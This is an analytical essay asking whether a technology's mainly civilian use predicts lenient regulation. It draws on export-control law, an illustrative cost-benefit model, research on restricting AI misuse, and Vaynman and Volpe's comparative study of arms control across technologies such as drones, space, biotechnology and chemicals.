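# Does a technology's dominant civilian use predict how leniently states regulate it?

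## The claim, its terms and how to test it

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, in a newer sense, both beneficial and harmful ones. A rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead, and a DNA synthesizer can help make a vaccine or a pathogen. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of arms control, that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so the label alone gives a regulator very little information.

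Anyone may buy some of these technologies in a shop, while others require a licence and a few are off limits to nearly everybody. A common explanation is that states regulate a technology permissively when most of its users are civilians with lawful purposes. Governments use this reasoning in disputes with each other. China has challenged American export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment at the World Trade Organization. As *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* recounts, the United States holds that the exports would help to modernise China's military, while China replies that semiconductors primarily serve civilian purposes. These claims could both be true, since a product can be mostly civilian and still be very useful to an army. The two governments disagree about which fact should determine the rules.

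The same reasoning applies to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. If the common explanation is correct, and if misuse is a small share of what people do with these models, their makers can expect lenient regulation.

### A strong form and a weak form

A technology's civilian share is the part of its use that is civilian and lawful. In its strong form, the claim is that a high civilian share is enough by itself to predict lenient rules, so one clear counterexample would refute it. If China is right that chips have a high civilian share, the American controls on them may already be a counterexample.

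The weak form is only that, other things equal, a higher civilian share means laxer rules. Vaynman and Volpe take the same "all else being equal" approach to arms control, trying to isolate the effect of a technology's features while granting that politics and power matter too. The weak form is hard to test because its defender can answer any counterexample by pointing to some other difference between the cases. Chemicals and satellites, for example, differ in so many ways that comparing them will never hold other things equal. The weak form can be tested fairly only where most of the background stays the same, as when one state changes its rules on one technology, or when two similar states treat the same technology differently.

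Both forms of the claim are predictions about what states do, whereas China's argument at the World Trade Organization is about what they ought to do. That argument could be good even if no government ever acted on it.

Dominant civilian use could also predict lenient regulation without causing it. In the preface to *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016), Robert Rosner remarks that "what is high precision today is run-of-the-mill tomorrow", and that rules can no longer be enforced on capabilities that were once rare. Civilian use and lax regulation would then appear together, but states would be relaxing the rules because they had stopped working, regardless of how they viewed civilian users. Leniency may instead depend on how much damage the gravest misuse could do, whether the technology is available from abroad, how many suppliers there are, or how hard it is to tell one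 use from another.

### Civilian against military, beneficial against harmful

The older sense of dual use comes from export control and concerns who uses a thing. European Union law applies the term to items that can have both civil and military uses, and American regulations are similar. Harris contrasts these definitions with one from a 2004 National Academy of Sciences report on biotechnology, where the dilemma is that the same technology can be used for human betterment or bioterrorism. A proposal Harris co-wrote at the University of Maryland covered accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

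In a 2018 letter in *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology), a University of Pennsylvania ethicist dates the newer sense of "dual use" to 2001, when Australian researchers inadvertently created a mousepox virus that was 100% lethal. The letter's main point is that the two senses do not coincide. A highly lethal virus is a poor weapon for an army, which could not control it after release, but that might not deter an apocalyptic cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. A drug that treats soldiers for post-traumatic stress is both military and beneficial.

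*When Intent Isn't Enough* (Impact Ethics, 2026) warns against equating civilian use with good and military use with bad. Its examples of harm are mostly civilian, such as contact-tracing data that could feed long-term surveillance and workplace software that managers repurpose to control their staff. The Pennsylvania letter was a reply to *The Limits of Dual Use* (Mahfoud, Aicardi and colleagues, 2018), which argues that sorting uses into good and bad raises intractable problems of interpretation and notes that governments differ even in how they define dual use. Information technology fits both senses of dual use, according to Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026).

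The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a legal line can be far from the civil–military one. The treaty text, published by the OPCW (the body that oversees the convention), permits the use of toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits their use for protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. A soldier may therefore use a toxic chemical lawfully, and civilian status does not protect someone who holds a nerve agent with intent to harm.

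In the older sense, the feared user is usually a foreign army, so leniency should show up mainly in export rules. The civilian share of use can fall anywhere from zero to nearly all, which makes it a promising predictor. In the newer sense, the feared user is a criminal, a terrorist or a careless laboratory, possibly inside the country, so domestic rules matter as much as export rules. The share is much less informative here, because terrorists are few and a simple count of uses would show that only a tiny part of almost any technology's use is harmful. The strong form of the claim would then predict lenient rules for practically everything, which is plainly too broad. Satellite imagery belongs mainly with the older sense and gene synthesis with the newer one, while chemicals, encryption and drones involve both.

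### How export control works

An export control is a rule that requires permission to send goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments usually begin with a list of items and their technical specifications. If an exporter's product is on the list, the exporter applies for a licence, stating what the product is, who will receive it and how it will be used. Officials then approve the export, refuse it or attach conditions.

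Export paperwork varies with the destination. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the EU regulation, general authorisations cover certain exports to countries such as Japan, Canada and the United States. An individual authorisation covers one exporter's sales to one end-user for up to two years. The same machine, with the same civilian share, can therefore be exported to Japan under a general authorisation but need a separate application for another country.

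End-use and end-user controls depend on what an item is for or who receives it, not on what the item is. In the European Union, an unlisted dual-use product still needs authorisation if the buyer intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Officials call such rules "catch-all" controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, adopted a version in 2003. According to its *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), exporters must seek permission once the authorities tell them that a shipment to an embargoed destination may have a military purpose. An exporter who already knows this must notify the authorities.

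Catch-all controls complicate the claim because they let a state be strict with dangerous buyers and leave everybody else alone. But they work only if officials can find out what a buyer is doing. A contributor to the National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) expected this to get much harder as commercial and military industry became more integrated. According to Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, international export control assumes that states know whom to direct it against, can control the movement of technology, and can define the items to be controlled.

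Civilian use counts for very little in the Wassenaar criteria, which states use to decide which dual-use items to list. An item qualifies if it is a major or key element of some military capability. States should then consider whether buyers can get it outside the group, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and whether another regime already covers it. The number of civilian users is not among the criteria. The one exception that supports the claim is a note under which the stricter "Sensitive List" should leave out "general commercially applied materials or components". Ordinary commercial use can therefore keep an item off the stricter list while it stays on the main one. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still includes the selection criteria alongside the lists that members agreed in 2025.

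### When the claim was law

American arms-export rules once came much closer to stating the claim. The United States keeps two main lists: the State Department's Munitions List, for arms, and the Commerce Department's Commerce Control List, for most dual-use goods. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2003), State could add an article to its list if it was designed or adapted for a military application, had no "predominant civil applications" and had no civilian equivalent in performance. Officials judged predominance by weighing the "number, variety and predominance" of the civil applications, along with the nature and capability of both the civil and the military ones.

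Even so, this was never the strong form of the claim. The same section also let State control an article with predominantly civil use if it had a military design and enough military or intelligence significance to make control necessary. Articles left off the Munitions List usually fell under Commerce, which has its own licence requirements. A high civilian share could therefore move an exporter to a different and perhaps more lenient regulator.

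The State Department gave up the predominance test in 2013. Its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) describes the standard as "difficult or impossible for many exporters to know", because military and civil markets change over the life of a product. The complaint is fair, since a firm knows its own customers but has no good way of counting everybody else's. For parts and components, the department turned to facts that are easier to check, such as whether an item is in production or still in development. For new additions to the Munitions List, the test became whether an article gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations' *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2020). That test depends on what the article can do and no longer on the size of its civilian market.

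### Three measures of civilian share

If exporters could not measure predominance, anyone testing the claim has the same problem. The obvious measures are the civilian shares of users, volume and revenue, which can give very different results. An imaginary satellite company might have 1,000 customers, of which 980 are farms, insurers and universities and 20 are defence ministries. If the ministries take 30% of the images but pay 60% of the revenue because they want the sharpest ones quickly, the company's civilian share is 98% by users, 70% by volume and 40% by revenue. A defender of the claim who may choose the measure after seeing the rules can explain lenient rules with the first figure and strict rules with the last.

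So the measure has to come first, and it should suit the technology. Volume makes sense for chemicals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a volume test. Its definition of a chemical weapons production facility covers plants that make a chemical with weapons potential and no permitted use above one tonne a year, but exempts plants with a capacity below one tonne. Because one tonne is an amount rather than a share, a chemical could exceed that threshold with a small lawful market, whatever fraction of the total that market was.

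Actual civilian use is a better guide than possible use, since nearly anything has a possible civilian use. When the State Department published a draft of its new aircraft list in 2011, one commenter asked it to leave out folding-wing systems because somebody had developed one for commercial use, though without selling it. The department refused in its final rule of 2013 because the technology had "no demonstrated commercial application". The result also depends on how broadly the technology is defined. Drones as a whole might be mostly civilian while drones that carry missiles are not, and a narrow enough category can produce almost any share of civilian use. The category should therefore match the one in the rule.

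### A scale for leniency

The other half of the claim needs a measure too. A five-step scale makes it possible to compare rules that look quite different on paper:

| Score | Kind of rule | What it asks of a buyer or seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No specific rule | Nothing beyond general law |
| 1 | Voluntary guidance | Nothing binding, though officials recommend precautions |
| 2 | Registration or reporting | Tell an authority what they hold, sell or ship |
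| 3 | Licence or customer check | Get permission first, or verify the customer |
| 4 | Quantity cap or ban for most holders | Stay under a limit, or do without |

Higher scores mean stricter rules. The steps are ordered but not equally spaced, so an average of several scores would mean little. The scale measures the rule, not its enforcement, so a licence requirement scores 3 whether the office grants every licence within a day or refuses half of them. One technology can have two export scores if the rule varies by destination, as European export rules do. A general authorisation that requires only registration and reports scores 2, and an individual licence scores 3.

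Domestic use, sale, export and emergency powers each need a separate score, because a state may regulate one leniently and another strictly, and a single score would hide the difference. For example, a state may let residents use a product freely but require a licence to export it, or leave ownership unrestricted but make shops check their customers. Emergency powers, which let a government suspend the ordinary rules in a war or crisis, are the easiest to overlook because they may go unused for decades. A government can use them to make a regime that seems lenient strict overnight, without passing a new law.

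### What would count against the claim

Three kinds of finding would count against the claim. A mostly civilian technology under strict rules would refute the strong form, though the weak form allows a few such exceptions. If the rules became stricter or looser while the civilian share stayed the same, that would be stronger evidence against the weak form, because something else must have changed the rules. The same is true if states regulate one technology differently even though its civilian share is similar in each of them.

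If technologies with a high civilian share are regulated leniently, the lenient rules could as easily be the cause of that share as the result, because civilians buy what the law lets them buy. Stronger support for the claim would come from cases where civilian use grew first, the rules loosened afterwards, and nothing else important changed in between.

The evidence comes from five technologies and differs in kind. For chemical precursors, the ingredients of explosives and poison gas as well as of ordinary products, the evidence is the text of the rules, some of which explicitly mention commercial use. Strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, shows change over time, since states regulated it both before and after ordinary people came to rely on it. Satellite imagery allows a comparison between states, because several governments have written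 rules for much the same product. Commercial drones show how governments react to misuse at home and war abroad. Gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, shows that rules can tighten without a change in use.

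## Why civilian use might lead to lenient rules, and what else might

A rule meant for a few wrongdoers usually burdens everyone who uses the product. If buyers of a common solvent had to fill in a form, and one buyer in 10,000 wanted it for a bomb, 9,999 other buyers would fill it in for every bomb-maker it might deter. This burden is the most direct reason to expect lenient rules for mostly civilian technologies, and American export law requires officials to consider it. In the U.S. Code's 2018 *Statement of policy* on export controls, Congress declared that the government should use them "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy".

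But this argument depends on how many lawful users there are and how much the rule burdens each of them, and the civilian share is only loosely related to either. A product with a million civilian users and no military ones has a civilian share of 100%. If a million soldiers start using it, the share drops to 50%, but the form burdens the civilians as much as before.

### Who lobbies, and who doesn't

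The people who bear these costs also have to make politicians notice, and millions of scattered users may be bad at that. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulatory politics by whether costs and benefits fall on a few identifiable groups or on the population at large. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of a book that Wilson edited, lists the four resulting types:

| | Benefits spread widely | Benefits concentrated |
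|---|---|---|
| Costs spread widely | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| Costs concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest-group politics |

Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, reads the scheme as classifying changes in policy, so one technology can fall under different types depending on who pays for a particular rule. A safety rule on a dual-use technology mostly benefits the public. If a handful of manufacturers pay for it, the politics are entrepreneurial. The firms have a strong reason to fight the rule, each member of the public has little reason to care, and the rule probably needs a determined politician or campaigner behind it. If the rule instead costs each of several million users a few dollars, the politics are majoritarian and nobody lobbies very hard.

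In a commentary on George Stigler's economic theory of regulation, Coglianese explains that businesses with large stakes in regulation often get their way because voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals and large groups struggle to organise.

A big civilian user base would therefore protect a technology mainly by giving some firms a lot of revenue to defend. For this mechanism, civilian share is best measured by revenue. The imaginary satellite company, which earns most of its money from defence ministries, would have less protection than its long list of civilian customers suggests.

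*Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of Harris's 2016 volume, describes how American biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies opposed on-site inspections during the failed attempt to add a compliance protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries that export nuclear reactors have also resisted tighter conditions on their sales, even though nuclear technology has few civilian applications. So a strong commercial interest can exist without a broad civilian market. Firms also don't always want leniency, since an established company may welcome a costly licence that keeps smaller competitors out (Wilson calls this client politics).

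### Too many transactions to inspect

Even a government that wanted strict rules might not have the staff to apply them. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American dual-use exports, processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 checks on how buyers were using American goods, or about one for every seventeen applications. Nearly all of these checks took place after the goods had shipped.

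In 1938 Congress let customs officers waive the duty on imports worth $1 or less, because collecting it cost more than it brought in. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption* (2026) recounts that Congress had raised the limit to $800 by 2016. With the higher limit and the growth of online shopping, exempt shipments rose from 139 million in 2015 to 1.36 billion in fiscal year 2024. The paperwork was minimal and often failed to identify the sender, the final recipient or even the contents.

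As the claim predicts, officials exempted a large volume of ordinary trade because checking it wasn't worth the trouble. But that volume later became a reason to tighten the rules. President Trump suspended the exemption for most imports in 2025, and in June 2026 U.S. Customs and Border Protection wrote the suspension into its own regulations for parcels arriving outside the postal network. The agency cited lost revenue and the difficulty of finding fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it among so many packages. It didn't need to open every box, because importers now have to file a proper customs entry for each shipment. This is an imperfect test, since the government also wanted to collect duties, which has nothing to do with dangerous goods, but evidently trade can lose its lenient treatment even when there is too much of it to inspect.

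Officials can also save effort by concentrating on unusual transactions, which helps sellers whose products have an ordinary civilian market. The first question on the Wassenaar Arrangement's advisory list for exporters is whether a product is still in development or has "not yet found many customers" at home. If the answer is yes, that is a reason to examine the sale more closely, but not to refuse it. But most of the other questions concern the customer, the shipping route and the payment, and the sale of a common product can raise concerns there as easily as the sale of a rare one.

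### Other explanations for the same rules

Harris compares nuclear, biological and information technology, and finds governments most able to control the first and least able to control the last. This fits the claim that civilian use leads to lenient rules, since nuclear technology has few civilian uses, biology has many and computing has practically no limit. But worst-case harm falls and the number of suppliers rises in the same order, so comparing these three technologies can't show which factor explains the difference. A nuclear weapon kills on a huge scale, whereas Harris considers cyberattacks only an indirect threat to life. Fewer than ten countries supplied reactors and the technology for enriching or reprocessing nuclear fuel, while some fifteen billion devices had internet connections when she wrote.

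Harris puts a lot of weight on harm. Large cyberattacks on Estonia's banks and the Saudi national oil company had not led to concerted controls on cyber weapons, and she suggests this may be because nobody died. She concludes that governments rarely accept restrictions on a dual-use technology unless the stakes are high enough, and that the stakes that have mattered most are human lives. But she is describing the restrictions governments accept on themselves, and they may impose stricter ones on their citizens.

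Foreign availability gives a government a different reason not to restrict exports, since refusing a sale achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere. In 1977, the U.S. Congress barred the president from controlling goods that foreigners supplied freely, in significant quantities and at comparable quality, unless he had adequate evidence that leaving them uncontrolled would damage national security. If he did control them, he had to open negotiations to cut off the foreign supply. Congress was less categorical in the 2018 policy, which called unilateral controls on widely available items "less effective" and said that the government should limit its use of such controls. Mass-market goods tend to have many makers, so foreign availability and civilian share will often rise together. But when a new foreign supplier enters the market and the mix of users stays the same, only the foreign availability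 explanation predicts more lenient rules.

A chokepoint has the opposite effect and makes a strict rule easy to administer. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the example of enriched uranium in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but they consider it somewhat enforceable because bomb-makers can't easily do without uranium. Civilian markets can have chokepoints too. If three factories made an ingredient used in every bottle of shampoo, a state could regulate the whole market strictly through those factories without burdening consumers.

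Constitutional limits work differently because they can rule out a restriction however well it would perform. A right to publish doesn't depend on how many people use it, so it should produce lenient rules for technologies that consist largely of information, whatever their civilian share. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that court rulings, along with executive action, helped to undo American limits on encryption. A ruling may also leave a restriction in place and change only the legal authority that officials rely on. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a law on emergency economic powers did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The ruling did not overturn the parcel suspension, but customs officials relied on their own statute when they issued their June regulation, and said they would have done the same without any presidential order.

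Commercial rivalry between states can lead a government to loosen controls to help its firms win markets, or tighten them to hold a rival back, even when people's use of the product hasn't changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed a ban on firearms exports to 36 countries, complaining that it had been "ceding overseas markets" to foreign manufacturers. In the same year it restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and added 142 organisations to its list of restricted parties.

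### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how these explanations fit together. It is only illustrative, and the dollar figures are invented. Suppose people use a technology N times and a fraction s of those uses is harmful. A rule costs c for each lawful use, so its total cost is N(1−s)c. Each harmful use does H of damage and the rule prevents a fraction e of it, which saves N·s·H·e. The rule pays when the saving is greater than the cost, which after rearranging means:

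s/(1−s) > c/(H·e)

The left side is the ratio of harmful to lawful uses, and the right side is the threshold that ratio must exceed. Suppose one use in 10,000 is harmful (s = 0.0001) and the rule prevents half of the damage (e = 0.5).

| Harm per harmful use (H) | Cost per lawful use (c) | Threshold | s/(1−s) | Does the rule pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1 | 0.0002 | about 0.0001 | No |
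| $10 billion | $1 | 2×10⁻¹⁰ | about 0.0001 | Yes |
| $10,000 | $0.10 | 0.00002 | about 0.0001 | Yes |

In the first row, a million uses include 100 harmful ones. The rule costs lawful users about $1 million and prevents $500,000 of damage, so leniency is the better policy. In the second row, the rule costs the same but prevents $500 billion of damage. In the third, a cheaper rule costs about $100,000 and still prevents $500,000 of damage. The lawful share is 99.99% in all three rows, so the share alone can't determine whether leniency is the better policy.

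Only the weak form of the claim holds. With c, H and e fixed, a smaller harmful share makes a rule less likely to be worthwhile. The rival explanations mostly concern c, H and e. Severe worst-case harm raises H. Foreign availability lowers e, because buyers who are refused can go to foreign suppliers. A chokepoint lowers c and may raise e. Easily distinguishable uses also lower c, because officials can leave civilians alone. Sales lost to foreign competitors count toward c. Constitutional limits fall outside the inequality because they forbid some rules even when those rules would be worthwhile.

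The second row is extreme, because H is an average and hardly any technology does $10 billion of damage at every misuse. A rare catastrophe can still account for much of the average. Suppose that out of a million harmful uses, one does $10 billion of damage and the rest do $10,000 each. The average doubles to about $20,000, and the $1 rule from the first row roughly breaks even. But this assumes that the rule works as well against the catastrophic attacker as against petty offenders. If that attacker always gets around it, the rule prevents only a quarter of the total damage and again costs more than it saves. Anyone who defends a strict rule by citing the worst case therefore needs to show that the rule would prevent it.

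### Do governments reason like this?

They may not, partly because they seldom have the numbers. DeLong reports the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection to Wilson's typology that often nobody knows how a rule's costs and benefits will be distributed. For a new technology, estimates of s and H may be little better than guesses.

Officials also have their own reasons to be cautious. Wilson was struck by the "defensive, threat-avoiding, scandal minimizing instincts" of regulatory agencies. DeLong relates that an official at the Food and Drug Administration sees a catastrophe in an approved drug that turns out to cause birth defects or cancer, but not in the deaths of patients whom earlier approval might have saved. An official who licenses dual-use goods is in much the same position, because the public will blame her for an attack with a product she approved but won't hear about the lawful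 sales she prevented. She has reason to act as though H were enormous and c were close to zero, which would make her rules stricter than would be optimal in the model.

Fear of ridicule pushes regulators the other way, toward leniency. According to DeLong, the American workplace-safety agency got into more trouble over a booklet warning farmers about slipping on manure than over any of its more important actions. A rule that inconveniences millions of people to guard against a remote danger is easy to mock, and this may protect some civilian technologies from strict rules better than any calculation of costs.

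Kapoor and Narayanan add a political reason why governments might choose restriction. Preparing hospitals, power grids and local governments for attacks takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. The executive branch can restrict a few AI companies on its own, and doing so is "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the firms that create the risk. If they are right, concentrating the burden on a few firms can make a rule easier to adopt, which doesn't fit a simple explanation in which the firms lobby and win. That would fit Wilson's view that regulatory politics, like disease, has no useful single explanation.

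### When restricting AI is warranted

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, take up the normative side of the problem and ask when anyone should limit what AI systems can do or who may use them. Nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders good uses, a conflict they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They express it as the product of two ratios. The Value Ratio divides the total harm from misuses by the total value of uses. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much harder an intervention hits misuse than use. (They define it the other way up in one passage, but in their equation, and in the argument they build on it, a high ratio is good.)

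This is the illustrative model in different notation. If v is the value of an average lawful use, the Value Ratio is s/(1−s) × H/v. A rule that prevents a fraction e of the harm and destroys a fraction c/v of the value of lawful use has a Targetedness Ratio of e ÷ (c/v). When the two ratios are multiplied, v cancels, leaving s/(1−s) × H·e/c. This product is greater than one exactly when the harm the rule prevents exceeds the value of the lawful use it destroys.

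Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late, by limiting the damage from misuse or punishing the culprit, because by then the facts are clearer. A developer whose model is asked how best to hack a network can't easily know whether the question came from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. Restrictions on capabilities become more attractive when later measures are inadequate, when the harm is large and when the restriction barely affects good uses.

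For these reasons, Anderljung and Hazell recommend different safeguards in two of their cases. In 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity setting of a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn, and within hours the program, running on a 2015 MacBook, had listed more than 40,000 toxins. Defending the public against unknown poisons is very hard, so Anderljung and Hazell favour running such programs behind an interface that blocks the most toxic results, with an approval process for scientists who need them. For spear phishing, meaning fraudulent emails tailored to one victim, they have more faith in better email security, because a fraudulent message can look just like an honest marketing email. Neither recommendation depends on an estimate of how many people misuse the software.

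A low rate of misuse still makes misuse harder to target, because false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a misuse detector had the same error rates and 100 of a million uses were harmful, it would catch 26 of them and flag about 90,000 lawful ones. So the harmful share affects a rule's burden on lawful users as well as its benefit, at least when the rule relies on detection.

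Anderljung and Hazell ended by asking for empirical estimates of the trade-off, and later published a journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025). Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), who include Anderljung, warn that limits on capabilities become less feasible as the number of AI developers grows. They want society to adapt to the risks as well, as it has with road accidents and smoking.

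In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why restriction becomes harder to justify over time. A terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. She asks the reader to imagine that a bomb required less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In the model's terms, c rises while e falls, so a rule that is worthwhile this year may not be in three years. She would accept a limited delay and use it as an "adaptation buffer" to strengthen defences. Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction gains a few months at most, because publicly available models follow so closely behind the leading ones.

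Other researchers have tried to make restrictions less burdensome for lawful users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and opening sensitive topics to people who verify who they are. A biologist, for example, might present a biosafety certificate before asking about viral surface proteins. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to isolate knowledge of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics within a single model, so that developers don't have to train a separate model for each class of user. The test model had 800 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

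Cheaper checks do not settle who should get what access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, acknowledges that levels of access are hard to justify without detailed models of the threat, which in effect means that H and e are unknown. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes the principle that access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase, and should also depend on whether its developers have demonstrated that it is safe. That principle does not take into account the proportion of users who are law-abiding.

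## Studies that compare many technologies

People can counter an example about uranium with one about encryption, so studies that compare many technologies ought to be better evidence. The most systematic is by Vaynman and Volpe, who examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from machine guns to satellites. They wanted to explain why states have managed to limit battleships and nuclear weapons by agreement, but not cyber weapons.

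### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

A state that signs an arms-control agreement wants to see enough of its rival's activity to catch cheating, while revealing as little as possible about its own other activities. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how badly these aims conflict.

One variable is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. The coder considers four attributes: whether the military and civilian versions differ physically (a battleship has armour and heavy guns that a freighter lacks), whether they come from the same equipment and methods, whether armed forces deploy the technology in recognisable ways, and how quickly somebody could convert the civilian version into a weapon. The coder weighs these without a formula and gives a single grade, high or low.

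The other feature is integration, the breadth of a technology's use. The coder considers how many tasks the technology performs, how cheap it is to develop and adopt, and whether advances in it spill over into other products. The coder grades integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Artillery, for example, has many military uses but hardly any civilian ones apart from avalanche control.

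If two countries agreed to ban armed drones but allow commercial ones, inspectors would have to go inside commercial factories because the two kinds can look alike (low distinguishability). The inspectors might learn trade secrets, such as the design of a power system, as well as how many permitted military drones the country could build in a war and which factories to bomb first. High integration makes these inspections riskier for the country being inspected.

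Combining the two features gives four predictions. Five of the technologies changed so much over time that they count twice, which makes 29 episodes in all.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: few obstacles to agreement (2 episodes) | Modest prospects: little or no inspection, to protect secrets (16 episodes) |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects: intrusive inspection or a narrow ban (6 episodes) | Worst prospects: a "dead zone" (5 episodes) |

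The results mostly follow the table. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warship tonnage without inspectors, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. Nuclear agreements needed inspectors on site, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Governments accepted the inspections because they revealed little about the rest of their forces. The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. Its one notable agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections and which the Soviet Union violated.

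Long-range rockets are probably the cleanest test, because military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart while their uses remained few. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Other scholars credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasised physical differences between the rockets.

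### How space technology moved into the dead zone

In 1969 an American analyst used public information about orbits and equipment to work out what most Soviet satellites were for. Spy satellites tended to fly over the poles, so that the earth's rotation brought a new strip of territory beneath them on each pass. It also helped that satellites then had few uses, mainly watching nuclear forces, warning of attack, relaying messages and doing science.

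The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no provisions for inspection. American officials believed that their own intelligence would catch any cheating large enough to matter. They also believed that missiles delivered warheads better and more cheaply than satellites could, so neither side had much reason to cheat.

During the 1970s spacecraft became much better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that it cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove the shuttle harmless. Meanwhile, satellites had begun to guide conventional forces and to serve shipping, surveying and communications. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban,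 and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites. Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89.

The timing fits the theory, but both features changed in the same decade, so this case can't show which mattered more. Relations between the superpowers also collapsed at the end of 1979, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the anti-satellite talks had stalled well before then, and that the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979.

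### What wide civilian use changes

The grades for four of the technologies show how much depends on civilian use:

| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Predicted prospects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, 1982–2006 | High | High | Low | Modest | Export-control agreements |
| Drones, 2006–2020 | Low | High | High | Worst | No new agreement |
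| Biotechnology, 1915–1953 | Low | Low | Low | Modest | Ban on use in war (1925) |
| Biotechnology, 1953–2020 | Low | Low | High | Worst | Ban without inspections (1972) |
| Space, 1957–1970 | High | Low | Low | Best | Outer Space Treaty (1967) |
| Space, 1970–2020 | Low | High | High | Worst | No ban on anti-satellite weapons |
| Chemicals, 1850–2020 | Low | Low | High | Modest | Ban with intrusive inspections (1990s) |

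All four technologies ended up with wide civilian use, and three of them ended up in the dead zone. In this account, civilian use makes a weapon harder to limit because inspectors would have to visit a great many businesses, and governments don't want foreigners learning those businesses' secrets. Two governments can therefore fail to limit a weapon even when both want to. The pattern is consistent with the claim that civilian use leads to leniency, but the account doesn't attribute it to concern for civilian users, such as farmers who fly drones.

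If that is right, civilian use protects a technology from limits only where an agreement would need inspectors. Explosives, ships and aircraft also have wide civilian uses, but states have limited some of their military versions because those look different from civilian ones, as a landmine does from a charge for blasting rock.

Chemicals are an awkward case because their wide civilian use did not prevent a strict treaty. The industry supplies virtually every part of the economy, and Vaynman and Volpe put its output at $3–4 trillion a year. The nerve agent sarin and the common industrial compound ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Yet inspectors visit commercial plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

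Chemicals also have the same grades as biotechnology since 1953, but the predictions for the two differ. Vaynman and Volpe justify this by whose concerns weighed more in the negotiations. Chemical companies were already subject to domestic inspections and by the 1990s had few secrets worth stealing. The treaty also let them lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. The biotechnology companies that opposed inspections, by contrast, were making discoveries they wanted to keep from competitors.

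This is plausible, but it relies on the same negotiations that the theory is supposed to explain. Nobody could have predicted from the grades alone which industry would accept inspectors. The difference seems to come from the value of trade secrets and each industry's experience of regulation, neither of which is the same as the amount of civilian use. The chemical industry's history even suggests that strict rules make further strict rules easier, since a company that already admits inspectors loses less by admitting a few more.

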